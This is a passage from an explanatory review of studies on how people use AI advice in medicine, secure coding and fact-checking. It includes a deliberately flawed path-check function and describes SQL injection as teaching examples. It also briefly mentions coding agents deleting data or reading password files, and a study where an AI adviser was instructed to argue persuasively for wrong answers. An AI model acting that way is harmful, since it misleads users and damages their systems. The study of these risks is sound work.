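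A smaller study of brain scans did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each read 20 scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in the wall of an artery) where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 of 30 for very experienced readers.

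Experience seems to have protected readers much better from the aneurysm software's errors than from those of Dratsch's simulated AI, though there were too few readers at each level of experience to be confident in this comparison. The difference may also be partly due to the task. An experienced reader can look at the spot the AI has marked and recognise a normal variant, whereas a mammogram rating is a judgement on a scale, with less to check it against.

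### Answers with citations

Unlike older software, language models can give clinicians written answers that cite their sources, and these citations should help clinicians catch errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook before answering a question and shows the passages it used.

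Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and its citations, judged whether each cited passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their original choice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

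The paper's counts also make it possible to work out how often CORA itself was right, and what happened when it was not.

| | Decisions | Physician right before seeing CORA | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73.4%) | 577 (89.6%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52.2%) | 31 (33.7%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (70.8%) | 608 (82.6%) |

CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for the physicians. CORA's wrong answers cut the physicians' accuracy on those questions from about half to a third, but they were too rare to outweigh the benefit of its right answers. If the physicians had kept responding to right answers and to wrong answers as they did here, CORA would have needed to be right only about 53% of the time to leave them no worse off.

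Chanda and colleagues use two measures to separate good reliance on AI advice from bad. Both count only cases in which following or rejecting the advice could change the outcome.

*Relative AI reliance* is how often physicians switched to CORA's answer when their initial answer was wrong and CORA's was right. They switched in 110 of 171 such cases (64.3%).

*Relative self-reliance* is the share of right answers that physicians kept when CORA was wrong. They kept 31 of 48, or 64.6%.

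Appropriate reliance would put both at 100%. Someone who copied every answer would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignored CORA would score the reverse. The physicians were in between, so they were using judgement, though not very reliably. Copying every answer would have produced a higher average, 87.5%. More than half of the physicians' final wrong answers (67 of 128) were on questions that CORA had got right. They failed to take up CORA's correct answer in 61 cases and gave up a right answer for its wrong advice in 17, so they lost far more right answers by relying on CORA too little than by relying on it too much.

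The citations made a large difference to both measures.

| | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected when CORA was right | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Right answers kept when CORA was wrong | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but almost never switched from right to wrong when they saw no support in the citations. Chanda and colleagues think that some passages made wrong answers look well founded because they concerned the right disease and drug, even though they lacked the fact needed to answer the question. They call this *grounding miscalibration*.

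Physicians had good reason to give more weight to CORA's answers when a citation seemed to support them. In the disagreements where one side was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) if a citation seemed supportive, and in 50 of 75 (67%) if none did. When a citation seemed supportive, physicians corrected 93 of their own errors and gave up 15 right answers, a net gain of 78. When none did, they corrected 17 errors and gave up 2 right answers, a net gain of 15.

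The citation result is also an association, based on groups of only 25 and 23 cases. The true figure behind the 34.8% could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 53%. The researchers did not vary the citations at random, and physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already half believed the answer may have rated the passage more generously because of that belief. To test the effect of the citations themselves, researchers would have to attach good, merely relevant and contradictory passages to both right and wrong answers, as Chanda and colleagues propose.

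No group reconsidered the questions without CORA, so some of the overall gain may come from thinking again. The study also used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence by CORA's own assessment, which were fewer than half of the full set. On questions its library doesn't cover, CORA might be wrong more often, and its citations might be more likely to match the topic without proving the answer.

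### Diagnosing written cases with a language model

CORA's users answered questions with a fixed list of answers, but in a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues graded physicians' open-ended reasoning about written cases: which diagnoses they considered, what evidence they saw for and against each, and what they would do next. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. The true difference could plausibly be from 4 points in favour of conventional resources to 8 points in favour of GPT-4. This null result is striking because the model alone scored 92%.

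Some of the same researchers suspected that physicians had not known how to use the chatbot, and they ran a second trial with the same cases and scoring scheme. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, set up a version of GPT-4 to work through each case in a fixed order. The model produced its own diagnoses, compared them with the physician's, listed where the two agreed and disagreed, and critiqued both. A facilitator showed the 70 participants how to paste in the whole case, so the model was not missing facts about the patient, a common problem in Bean's trial.

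Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own answer before consulting the AI, and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than either group that used it. The model had made almost no difference as an open chat window, but it helped considerably once the researchers organised how people used it.

The improved workflow probably isn't the whole explanation. Only 8% of participants in the second trial had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the first. The 75% baseline also came from the initial answers of the physicians who consulted the AI second, so their gain includes any improvement they would have made by reconsidering on their own. On the parts of the score covering the final diagnosis and next steps, these physicians improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12.

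Everett and colleagues also found that the physicians influenced the AI, even though it was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. An AI that repeats a physician's diagnoses is a poor check on them. A model-level test that supplied only the case would not detect this problem, because the error enters through the physician's answer.

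A more recent trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), used a stronger model and harder cases. The 97 physicians, mostly kidney specialists, could give up to three diagnoses per case. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw a suggestion GPT-5 had prepared in advance and could revise their answers.

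| Trial | Comparison group | With AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% (conventional resources) | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% (conventional resources) | 85% AI first, 82% AI second | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% (no AI or other resources) | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The scores are not comparable across trials, because the nephrology trial counted correct diagnoses while the other two graded reasoning. In the nephrology trial, the AI group scored about 20 points above the comparison group and about 20 points below GPT-5, mainly because physicians often did not believe GPT-5 when it was right. GPT-5 had the right diagnosis in 178 cases that the physician had got wrong, but physicians accepted the correction in only 85.

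Only one of the 69 answers that were right at the start became wrong after a wrong suggestion. CORA's users lost 17 of 48 right answers to wrong advice, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 69 appear to be all the initially right answers in the AI group, including those where GPT-5 was right too. The gain also depends partly on the comparison group, which had no reference works to consult. Goh's physicians did, and adding GPT-4 gave them no clear benefit.

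### How physicians respond when the model is wrong

Training in how to use AI may well help doctors accept good advice, but it is less clear that it teaches them to reject bad advice. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where physicians who had taken an AI course scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. Sánchez's review includes a recent trial in which deliberately wrong model advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Planting errors is an efficient way to study how people react to them, but as with Dratsch's experiment, it cannot show how often physicians would meet such errors in practice.

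It is also easy to blame the AI for mistakes that physicians would have made anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) uses the AI's naturally occurring errors to estimate how common such mistakes are. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses as the conversation went on. In the others, the assistant ran in the background, hidden from the doctor.

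When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see the suggestion and in 38.8% if they could not. More than two-thirds of the apparent overtrust may therefore have come from symptoms that misled both the doctors and the software. The study was small enough that the remaining 17-point difference could be due to chance. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list included the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. The cases were deliberately difficult, the doctors could not look anything up, and the researchers' affiliations include the assistant's manufacturer.

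How a model words its advice also affects whether people follow its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases from images and short descriptions. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

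Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than the control group by 12.2 percentage points. The single diagnosis and the list gave gains of 5.0 and 2.5 points, neither statistically significant. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was sound. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so in 30% of cases.

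A developer choosing between these formats on output scores alone could easily have missed this. The list contained the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, as often as the step-by-step answer was right. Counting only the list's first diagnosis gave a score of 65%, which would have pointed to the better format but would not have shown how readily radiologists accepted the list's wrong first choice. Each format produced only four to seven wrong first choices in the 20 cases, so the exact rates could be quite different with other patients.

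## Programmers writing security-sensitive code with an assistant

A programmer can run suggested code immediately, whereas a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a suggestion was right. Running the code exposes many ordinary mistakes, because the program crashes or gives a wrong answer. Running it is much less likely to expose security weaknesses, which often have no visible effect until somebody attacks the program.

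### A weakness that runs correctly

Suppose a website lets people open files in a folder called "safedir" and must keep them out of the rest of the computer. A programmer asks an assistant for a function that does this and gets four lines of Python:

```python
def open_file(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

The function refuses any path that doesn't begin with "/safedir" and opens the file otherwise.

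| Path requested | What the function does | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| /safedir/notes.txt | Opens the notes | Yes |
| /payroll/salaries.txt | Refuses | Yes |
| /safedir/../payroll/salaries.txt | Opens the salaries file | No |

Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so the third path enters safedir, leaves it and ends at the salaries. A programmer who tries only the first two paths will think the function works. The fix is to work out where a path leads before checking it.

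In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues asked participants to write a function that opens files only inside a given folder. The assistant frequently produced a flawed check for whether a file was in the folder. One participant asked for a function that opened a file, then asked the assistant to block files outside the folder, and accepted the flawed result.

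### How researchers test a model's code

A model-level test of code security gives the model a task that it could complete with or without a particular weakness, then counts how many of its solutions contain that weakness. Test designers usually choose weaknesses from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of known types of flaw. In 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues ran an early test of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. They found weaknesses in about 40% of 1,689 programs, according to *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026).

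Many tests scan the code for known insecure patterns. The security company Veracode uses its own scanner, and its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models over four years, and 68% for GPT-5.5, the best of the latest group. But a scanner misses insecure code that matches none of its rules. A model can also avoid every weakness by writing code that does nothing, as *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) points out. Newer tests therefore run the program to see whether it works, and then attack it.

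In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 150 real vulnerabilities. They turned each vulnerability into three tasks, ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of a program. The instructions describe what the software should do and never mention security. Five of the six models tested produced working code in about 90% of tasks. Of these five, Claude Fable 5 did best on security, producing code that was both working and secure in 25.1% of tasks. The others did so in 16.4% to 24.7%.

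These scores don't show that models have become less secure since 2021. Wu, Ge and colleagues favoured difficult vulnerabilities, and a program fails their test if it is insecure or doesn't work.

The scores also depend on what the user asks for. When the researchers added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 points, and a fourth gained only one. The reminder helped little with weaknesses that depend on a policy the programmer may know but hasn't stated, such as which data the program should keep private.

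### The experiment by Perry and colleagues

Perry and colleagues studied what happens when people can accept, change or reject a model's code. They recruited students at two American universities and a few professional programmers, and randomly assigned 33 of them to use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web while working on five tasks, and the researchers graded the answers by hand.

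| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Add a digital signature to a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Restrict access to one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on the first four tasks. On the encryption task, they were more likely to use trivial ciphers, such as replacing each letter with another. On the signature task, their most common error was unsafe randomness, which came from the software library they used. On the database task, the assistant often wrote code that put the user's text straight into a database command. An attacker could then type a command in place of a name, and the database would run it. This attack is called *SQL injection*.

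The groups were small, so the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each person in the group without the assistant accounts for seven percentage points of that group's result. When the researchers pooled the tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). No single task met the threshold in that analysis after they corrected for testing several tasks.

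The paper also reports the database results inconsistently. According to the text, 7% of people without the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 36% of those with it, but the table implies 21% for the group without it. The difference between the groups is statistically significant if the 7% figure is correct, but not if the 21% figure is.

On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it. Among participants who wrote insecure encryption code, the average rating was about 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. Those who wrote insecure code without the assistant were more likely to suspect it, and so perhaps to ask for help.

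Within the assistant group, people who wrote secure code tended to trust the assistant less. On the folder task, the average trust rating was 1.5 among those with secure answers and 4.0 among those with insecure answers. The gap was wider on the signature task, but only one person in the assistant group answered it securely.

People with security experience also copied less of the assistant's output on most tasks. On the database task, they copied 7% of its suggestions, compared with 25% for people without such experience.

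How people wrote and revised their requests also mattered. Some participants used the assistant's last answer as their next prompt, which can carry a weakness forward. This was common among prompts whose output people accepted, but much less common among prompts that led to secure answers. Secure answers more often came from people who described the task or supplied part of the code themselves. Participants who adjusted the assistant's *temperature*, which controls how varied its output is, also wrote insecure code less often. On the encryption task, 20% of them wrote insecure code, compared with 70% of those who left the setting alone.

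These results don't show that editing prompts or changing settings makes code safer, because a skilled programmer may do both and would write safer code anyway. Perry and colleagues also report that 87% of secure answers needed substantial edits, but they measured this by how far the final code differed from the assistant's closest suggestion. A participant who ignored the assistant and wrote the code alone would also count as having edited heavily.

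### Why another early study found little effect

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found almost no harm from a similar assistant. The researchers asked 58 students to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, and half of the students got suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. The researchers read all the code, counted its weaknesses, and concluded that students with the assistant wrote severe weaknesses at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without it.

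Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. Most of Perry's tasks depended on a choice, such as which cipher or library to use. People searching the web might well see a warning about the bad options, and people with an assistant may search less. Most weaknesses in the shopping-list program came from careless memory handling, and students made these mistakes with or without help. Perry's own C task showed no clear harm from the assistant either.

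Most participants in both studies were students, so experience explains little of the difference in results. But Perry's participants had two hours for everything and could request a complete answer, while Sandoval's had two weeks and saw short suggestions. Having more time and less code to read at once may have helped Sandoval's participants notice bad suggestions.

The results also depend on how each study measured security. Perry and colleagues counted answers with no security mistakes, while Sandoval and colleagues mainly counted weaknesses per line of code. In the Sandoval study, students with the assistant had up to 22% fewer severe weaknesses per line but about 5% more per function (2.24 against 2.14 in functions that passed the basic tests). A long function has fewer weaknesses per line than a short one with the same number of weaknesses.

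Sandoval and colleagues also had the model write the program alone. In the five model-written programs that they checked by hand, functions that compiled had an average of 2.02 severe weaknesses, compared with 2.21 for students with the assistant and 2.09 for students without it. Because the model's code had about as many severe weaknesses as the students' code, its suggestions could do little to make their code better or worse. In the assistant group, people wrote 60% of the code and introduced 63% of the weaknesses.

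The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed. In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, Egli and Balebako (2026) attribute much of the conflict in this field to inconsistent methods. They propose giving people and models identical instructions, running all the code in the same environment and checking that it works before judging its security.

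### Added risk and false confidence

Pearce's test had already found weaknesses in about 40% of Copilot's programs, so nobody had grounds to call this generation of assistants safe. In Perry's experiment, people using Codex wrote less secure code on most tasks, as Pearce's test would suggest, so the result is not a reversal. The experiment also gave evidence that the assistant made people more confident in their code, which no test of the model alone could have measured.

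In a strict reversal, the assistant with better security scores would lead people to write less secure software than another assistant would. No published experiment seems to have shown this. Jost and colleagues came closest when they hired 159 developers to build a small web application with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version, which ran on a different model. They scored each working program by how many of five common weaknesses it avoided. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini.

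These differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that the paid version made developers careless. Developers also did not trust it significantly more than the free version. Jost and colleagues did not test the two models alone, so their study can't show whether the paid version would have scored better that way. They also excluded 30 participants for using the wrong tools, 23 of them from the two Gemini groups, which may have made the groups less comparable.

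The effect of using AI varied by weakness. Developers stored passwords insecurely in 40% of programs written without AI and about 19% of those written with Gemini. In all three groups, more than nine in ten programs were open to an attack that tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending unwanted requests. So an assistant can help with a familiar problem like password storage and still leave other weaknesses in the same program.

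Another experiment shows that an assistant can increase the number of working but insecure programs without making each program less secure. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one with Copilot running GPT-4o and one without AI. The harder task was to write a program that gets permission to read a user's Gmail account. Without Copilot, 10 of 22 developers wrote a program that worked, compared with 20 of 22 with it. No program in either group was fully secure, so Copilot doubled the number of insecure programs that worked well enough to release.

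The developers knew that the researchers would judge security, but only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. One of them asked for a security review and received useful advice, but didn't act on it. Few developers in either group recognised that their code was insecure, and Copilot made no significant difference to this, so the study doesn't confirm Perry's finding that programmers with an assistant were more confident that their code was secure.

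Mousavi and colleagues later added a request for a security review to 38 of the saved conversations. Copilot corrected an outdated or unspecified encryption protocol in 13 of 14 cases, but added a missing check on the server's identity in only 42% of cases. On the Gmail task, it never mentioned several of the weaknesses. Asking for secure code takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile, but a developer who treats the reply as a full review will miss many problems.

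### Coding agents and human review

Perry's and Sandoval's studies describe an outdated way of working, in which Codex completed a function or a few lines and the programmer put the pieces together. Today's *coding agents* write whole programs, run them and fix their own errors. In *vibe coding*, the user describes what the software should do and leaves the rest to the agent. A user who never reads the code has almost no chance of noticing the flaw in the folder example.

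No controlled experiment seems to have compared the security of software that people build with and without current agents. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the publicly available applications it examined, and rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical. But the study had no comparison group, and software written by hand is often insecure too. Perry and colleagues cite an earlier study that found vulnerabilities from misused encryption tools in 95% of Android apps.

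Much now depends on whether people review the code that agents write. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 52% said they carefully review most or all of the generated code, and 38% said they rely on automated tests. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the amount of code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

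Agents can also do damage that reading the code will not reveal, for example by deleting data or opening a file of passwords while they work. Many agents ask permission before such actions. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, and people may overstate how careful they are.

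Records from shared software projects are less encouraging. In these projects, a programmer or agent proposes a change, called a *pull request*, for others to review before it is added to the software. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing that took place. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Both findings can be true if people skip many changes and work harder on the rest.

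*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that studies have reached conflicting results on whether projects accept agents' changes more or less often than people's. The studies draw largely on the same data, but their results depend on which agents and projects they include.

The formula for harm in use requires the share of weaknesses that reviewers find, but these studies measure how much reviewing people do. Researchers could measure that share by planting known weaknesses in agent-written programs and asking developers to review the code, much as Dratsch planted wrong suggestions for radiologists.

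A second model might find some of the weaknesses that people miss. In the test by Wu, Ge and colleagues, at least one of the six models produced working, secure code for 44% of the tasks, while the best single model did so for 25.1%. The researchers suggest having one model review another's code but did not test how well this works. Only 12% of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues said they use another AI tool for review.

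## People looking up facts and checking claims

People who ask a chatbot about a car or a news story often get no sign of whether the answer was right, whereas a programmer who runs insecure code at least learns whether it works. The chatbot is also an alternative to search engines, which most people already use well.

### Asking a language model instead of searching

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run with 90 Americans in the spring of 2023. Participants imagined running a delivery service and chose between two cars in each of five rounds. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every round had a correct answer. About half of the participants used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered each query in sentences.

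The first four rounds used popular cars, which the tool handled well. The researchers chose the fifth round, about a Toyota 4Runner, because the tool tended to get it wrong. The question asked for the cargo space with the rear seats folded down, but the tool often gave the space with them up.

| | Language model | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Time per round | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Right choice, four routine rounds | 95.3% | 92.3% |
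| Right choice, round with the Toyota | 47% | 93% |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.41 | 3.10 |

In the routine rounds, people took half as long with the language model as with the search engine, and the three-point difference in accuracy could be due to chance. In the round with the Toyota, people did far worse with the language model than with the search engine. The model also did badly on this question when tested alone, so human use did not reverse the test result. A test that covered only popular cars would have missed the problem.

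Even if the three-point advantage on routine questions is real, people would make more right choices overall with the search engine if more than about 6% of questions were as troublesome as the last one.

The participants' queries show that 27 of the 51 people using the language model got a wrong answer from it in the last round, and all 27 then chose the wrong car. In the formula for harm in use, the share of errors caught was therefore zero. None of them asked about a figure again after seeing a wrong one, even though the model had listed an oddly small cargo space for a large car. They also had little idea that anything had gone wrong, as people on average rated the language model's results as no less reliable than the search engine's.

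How people phrased the question also mattered. Of the 30 people who sent a single query in that round, 23 got a wrong answer, and most of them had pasted in the researchers' question. The seven who got a right answer had tended to reword it. All 11 people who sent four or more queries got correct answers. A test with one fixed wording per question would have measured the model's accuracy here as close to 0% or 100%, depending on the wording.

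### Explanations and verdicts on doubtful claims

People also use chatbots to check something they have already heard. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true, with 20 claims per worker. The claims were hard to judge because they came from a game in which players write statements to fool other players. One group saw only the claim. A second also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, much as a search engine might present them. A third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT, which had read the same passages and gave its own verdict.

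| | Claim only | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Claims ChatGPT got right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Claims ChatGPT got wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

People judged 59% of the claims correctly without help and 74% with ChatGPT's explanations, still short of the 78% ChatGPT got right alone. There was no detectable difference in accuracy between using the explanations and using the passages, but people were again faster with the explanations, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half.

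The averages combine two opposite effects. People did 8 points better with the explanations than with the passages when ChatGPT was right, but 19 points worse when it was wrong. If they kept responding in the same way, ChatGPT would need to be right about 70% of the time for its explanations to match the passages. It exceeded that rate only because it had the passages to work from. Without them, it judged 59.5% of the claims correctly.

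Participants often said that an explanation convinced them because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Similarly, physicians gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support CORA's mistake. Other participants said they knew nothing about the subject and simply trusted ChatGPT.

When people did catch an error, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. A better model would presumably contradict itself less often, so its users would lose their most useful clue that an answer is wrong.

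Si and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, ChatGPT argued both that the claim was true and that it was false, and people decided between the arguments. This raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT's ordinary explanation got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the rest. Because ChatGPT was usually right, the remedy lowered accuracy overall.

The other remedy was to show the passages and the explanation together. Accuracy was 87% when the explanation was right and 43% when it was wrong. Si and colleagues conclude that the combination offers no benefit over passages alone, but with only 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

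In a much larger experiment, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 real political news headlines, 20 true and 20 false. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Within each set, a control group saw only the headlines, another group also saw ChatGPT's assessment under each one, and a third could click to reveal it.

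The researchers had asked ChatGPT whether each headline was likely to be true, then sorted its replies into three verdicts.

| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but its assessments did not improve people's *discernment*, which is the share of true headlines they believe minus the share of false ones. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who saw every assessment than in the control group, with a margin of error from a 10-point fall to a 1-point rise. It barely changed among people who could choose whether to see them. Willingness to share true rather than false news did not improve either.

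The 90% score that makes this a null result covers only false headlines, and a program that called every headline false would score 100% on it. ChatGPT gave the right verdict on 21 of the 40 headlines, so a test on all of them would have given less reason to expect a benefit.

Even so, people could have learned more from the verdicts than they did. A reader who believed every headline that ChatGPT did not call false would have accepted 16 of the 20 true ones and only 2 of the false ones, a discernment of 70 points. But nobody had told readers that ChatGPT was usually unsure about true news, which they would have needed to know to use the verdicts this way.

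DeVerna and colleagues also looked at each kind of verdict separately. Seeing ChatGPT's assessments lowered belief in the four true headlines it had called false by 12.75 percentage points, and raised belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about by 9.12 points. Spread over all the headlines, these two effects account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point fall in average discernment. Belief in the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT had identified correctly, where it should have helped most, did not fall significantly.

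These breakdowns were exploratory and used very few headlines, so other news could easily give different figures. The model is also old and had no access to current news. This may be why it gave unsure answers about so many of the true headlines, which were more recent than the false ones. *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models* (Quelle and Bovet, 2024) found that models check claims better when they can retrieve relevant information, as current chatbots routinely do.

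Fact checks written by people worked much better in the same experiment, raising discernment by 18 points. Most of the gain came from greater belief in true headlines, on which ChatGPT had offered little help. The human checks were always right, opened by stating plainly that the claim was true or false, and commented on the publisher's reputation. The researchers also collected responses to them a year later, at reviewers' request. Given these differences, the result doesn't show that readers reject a verdict because it comes from a machine.

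People who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's assessments looked at slightly more than half of them. When they looked, they were more likely to believe a false headline than people who had not looked, even if ChatGPT had correctly labeled it false. Most likely, people checked stories they already believed and then ignored the answer. People also choose what to check outside an experiment, so a fact-checker may mostly reach readers who have already made up their minds.

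### Telling users which answers are doubtful

One response is to warn people when an answer may be wrong. In a second experiment, with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured the measurements in the tool's answers by the probability the model had assigned each number while generating it. They used the older GPT-3, which made these probabilities available. One group saw no colours, another saw improbable numbers in red, and a third saw improbable numbers in red and probable ones in green.

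On a question where the tool's first answer was often wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red alone and 58% with both colours. Accuracy on easy questions hardly changed. The colours worked by making people check the tool's answers. Among those who began by asking for the whole comparison at once, 15 of 31 with colours sent a useful follow-up query, compared with 2 of 19 without.

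The researchers set up the tool so that its mistakes would usually appear in red and a second query would usually get correct figures. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a warning that works, but not whether a model can produce one. If a model were confidently wrong, its mistake would appear in green. Even with a good warning, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car.

DeVerna's experiment suggests that a vague admission of doubt can backfire. People who saw a red number knew exactly what to check and had the tool in front of them to do it. A typical unsure reply from ChatGPT was that a headline was possible but that ChatGPT had no information about the event. Some readers may have taken this as mild support.

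Readers can also draw conclusions from the absence of a warning. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that putting social media warnings on some false news headlines made people rate the headlines without warnings as more accurate. A missing warning could mean that nobody has checked the story or that somebody has checked it and found nothing wrong. The medical students in Lyell's experiment made a similar inference when they missed more dangerous drugs with alert software that stayed silent than with no alert software.

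No AI model was involved, but the same problem could affect an automated fact-checker that is never wrong about the stories it marks. Whether such a system does harm overall depends on what share of false stories it misses. Suppose a warning lowers belief in a false story by 10 points and raises belief in each unmarked false story by 2. The effects cancel if the system marks one false story in six. If it marks fewer, the result is a reversal, because readers believe more false news than they would without warnings. If it marks more, the warnings help, but less than their effect on marked stories would suggest. This calculation leaves out any increase in belief in unmarked true stories, which would be a benefit.

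In practice, fact-checkers may well cover only a small share of stories, because, as Pennycook and colleagues point out, misinformation is much easier to produce than to debunk. They propose also tagging stories that pass a check, so that a missing tag clearly means a story hasn't been checked. According to MIT News, adding "Verified" tags to true stories eliminated the problem in their experiments, which had 6,739 participants in total.

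Later studies disagree about whether warning labels make even the labelled posts less credible. Zhang, a researcher at the University of Iowa, found that labels on misleading posts about immigration on X did not directly make those posts less credible to readers. This finding is not evidence for or against the effect on unlabelled posts. The size of that effect for AI fact-checkers is unknown, and it probably depends on how many stories carry a warning and what readers think it means when a story has none.

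### Learning how far to trust an adviser

If warnings are unreliable, people might still learn from experience which systems to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered those five again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer, correct or not.

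The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. It always argued for the right answer with some people and for the wrong one with others. The first two experiments also had an adviser that was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer.

| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
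|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: unsure participants, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: unsure participants, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: confident participants, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Experiment 3: confident participants, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

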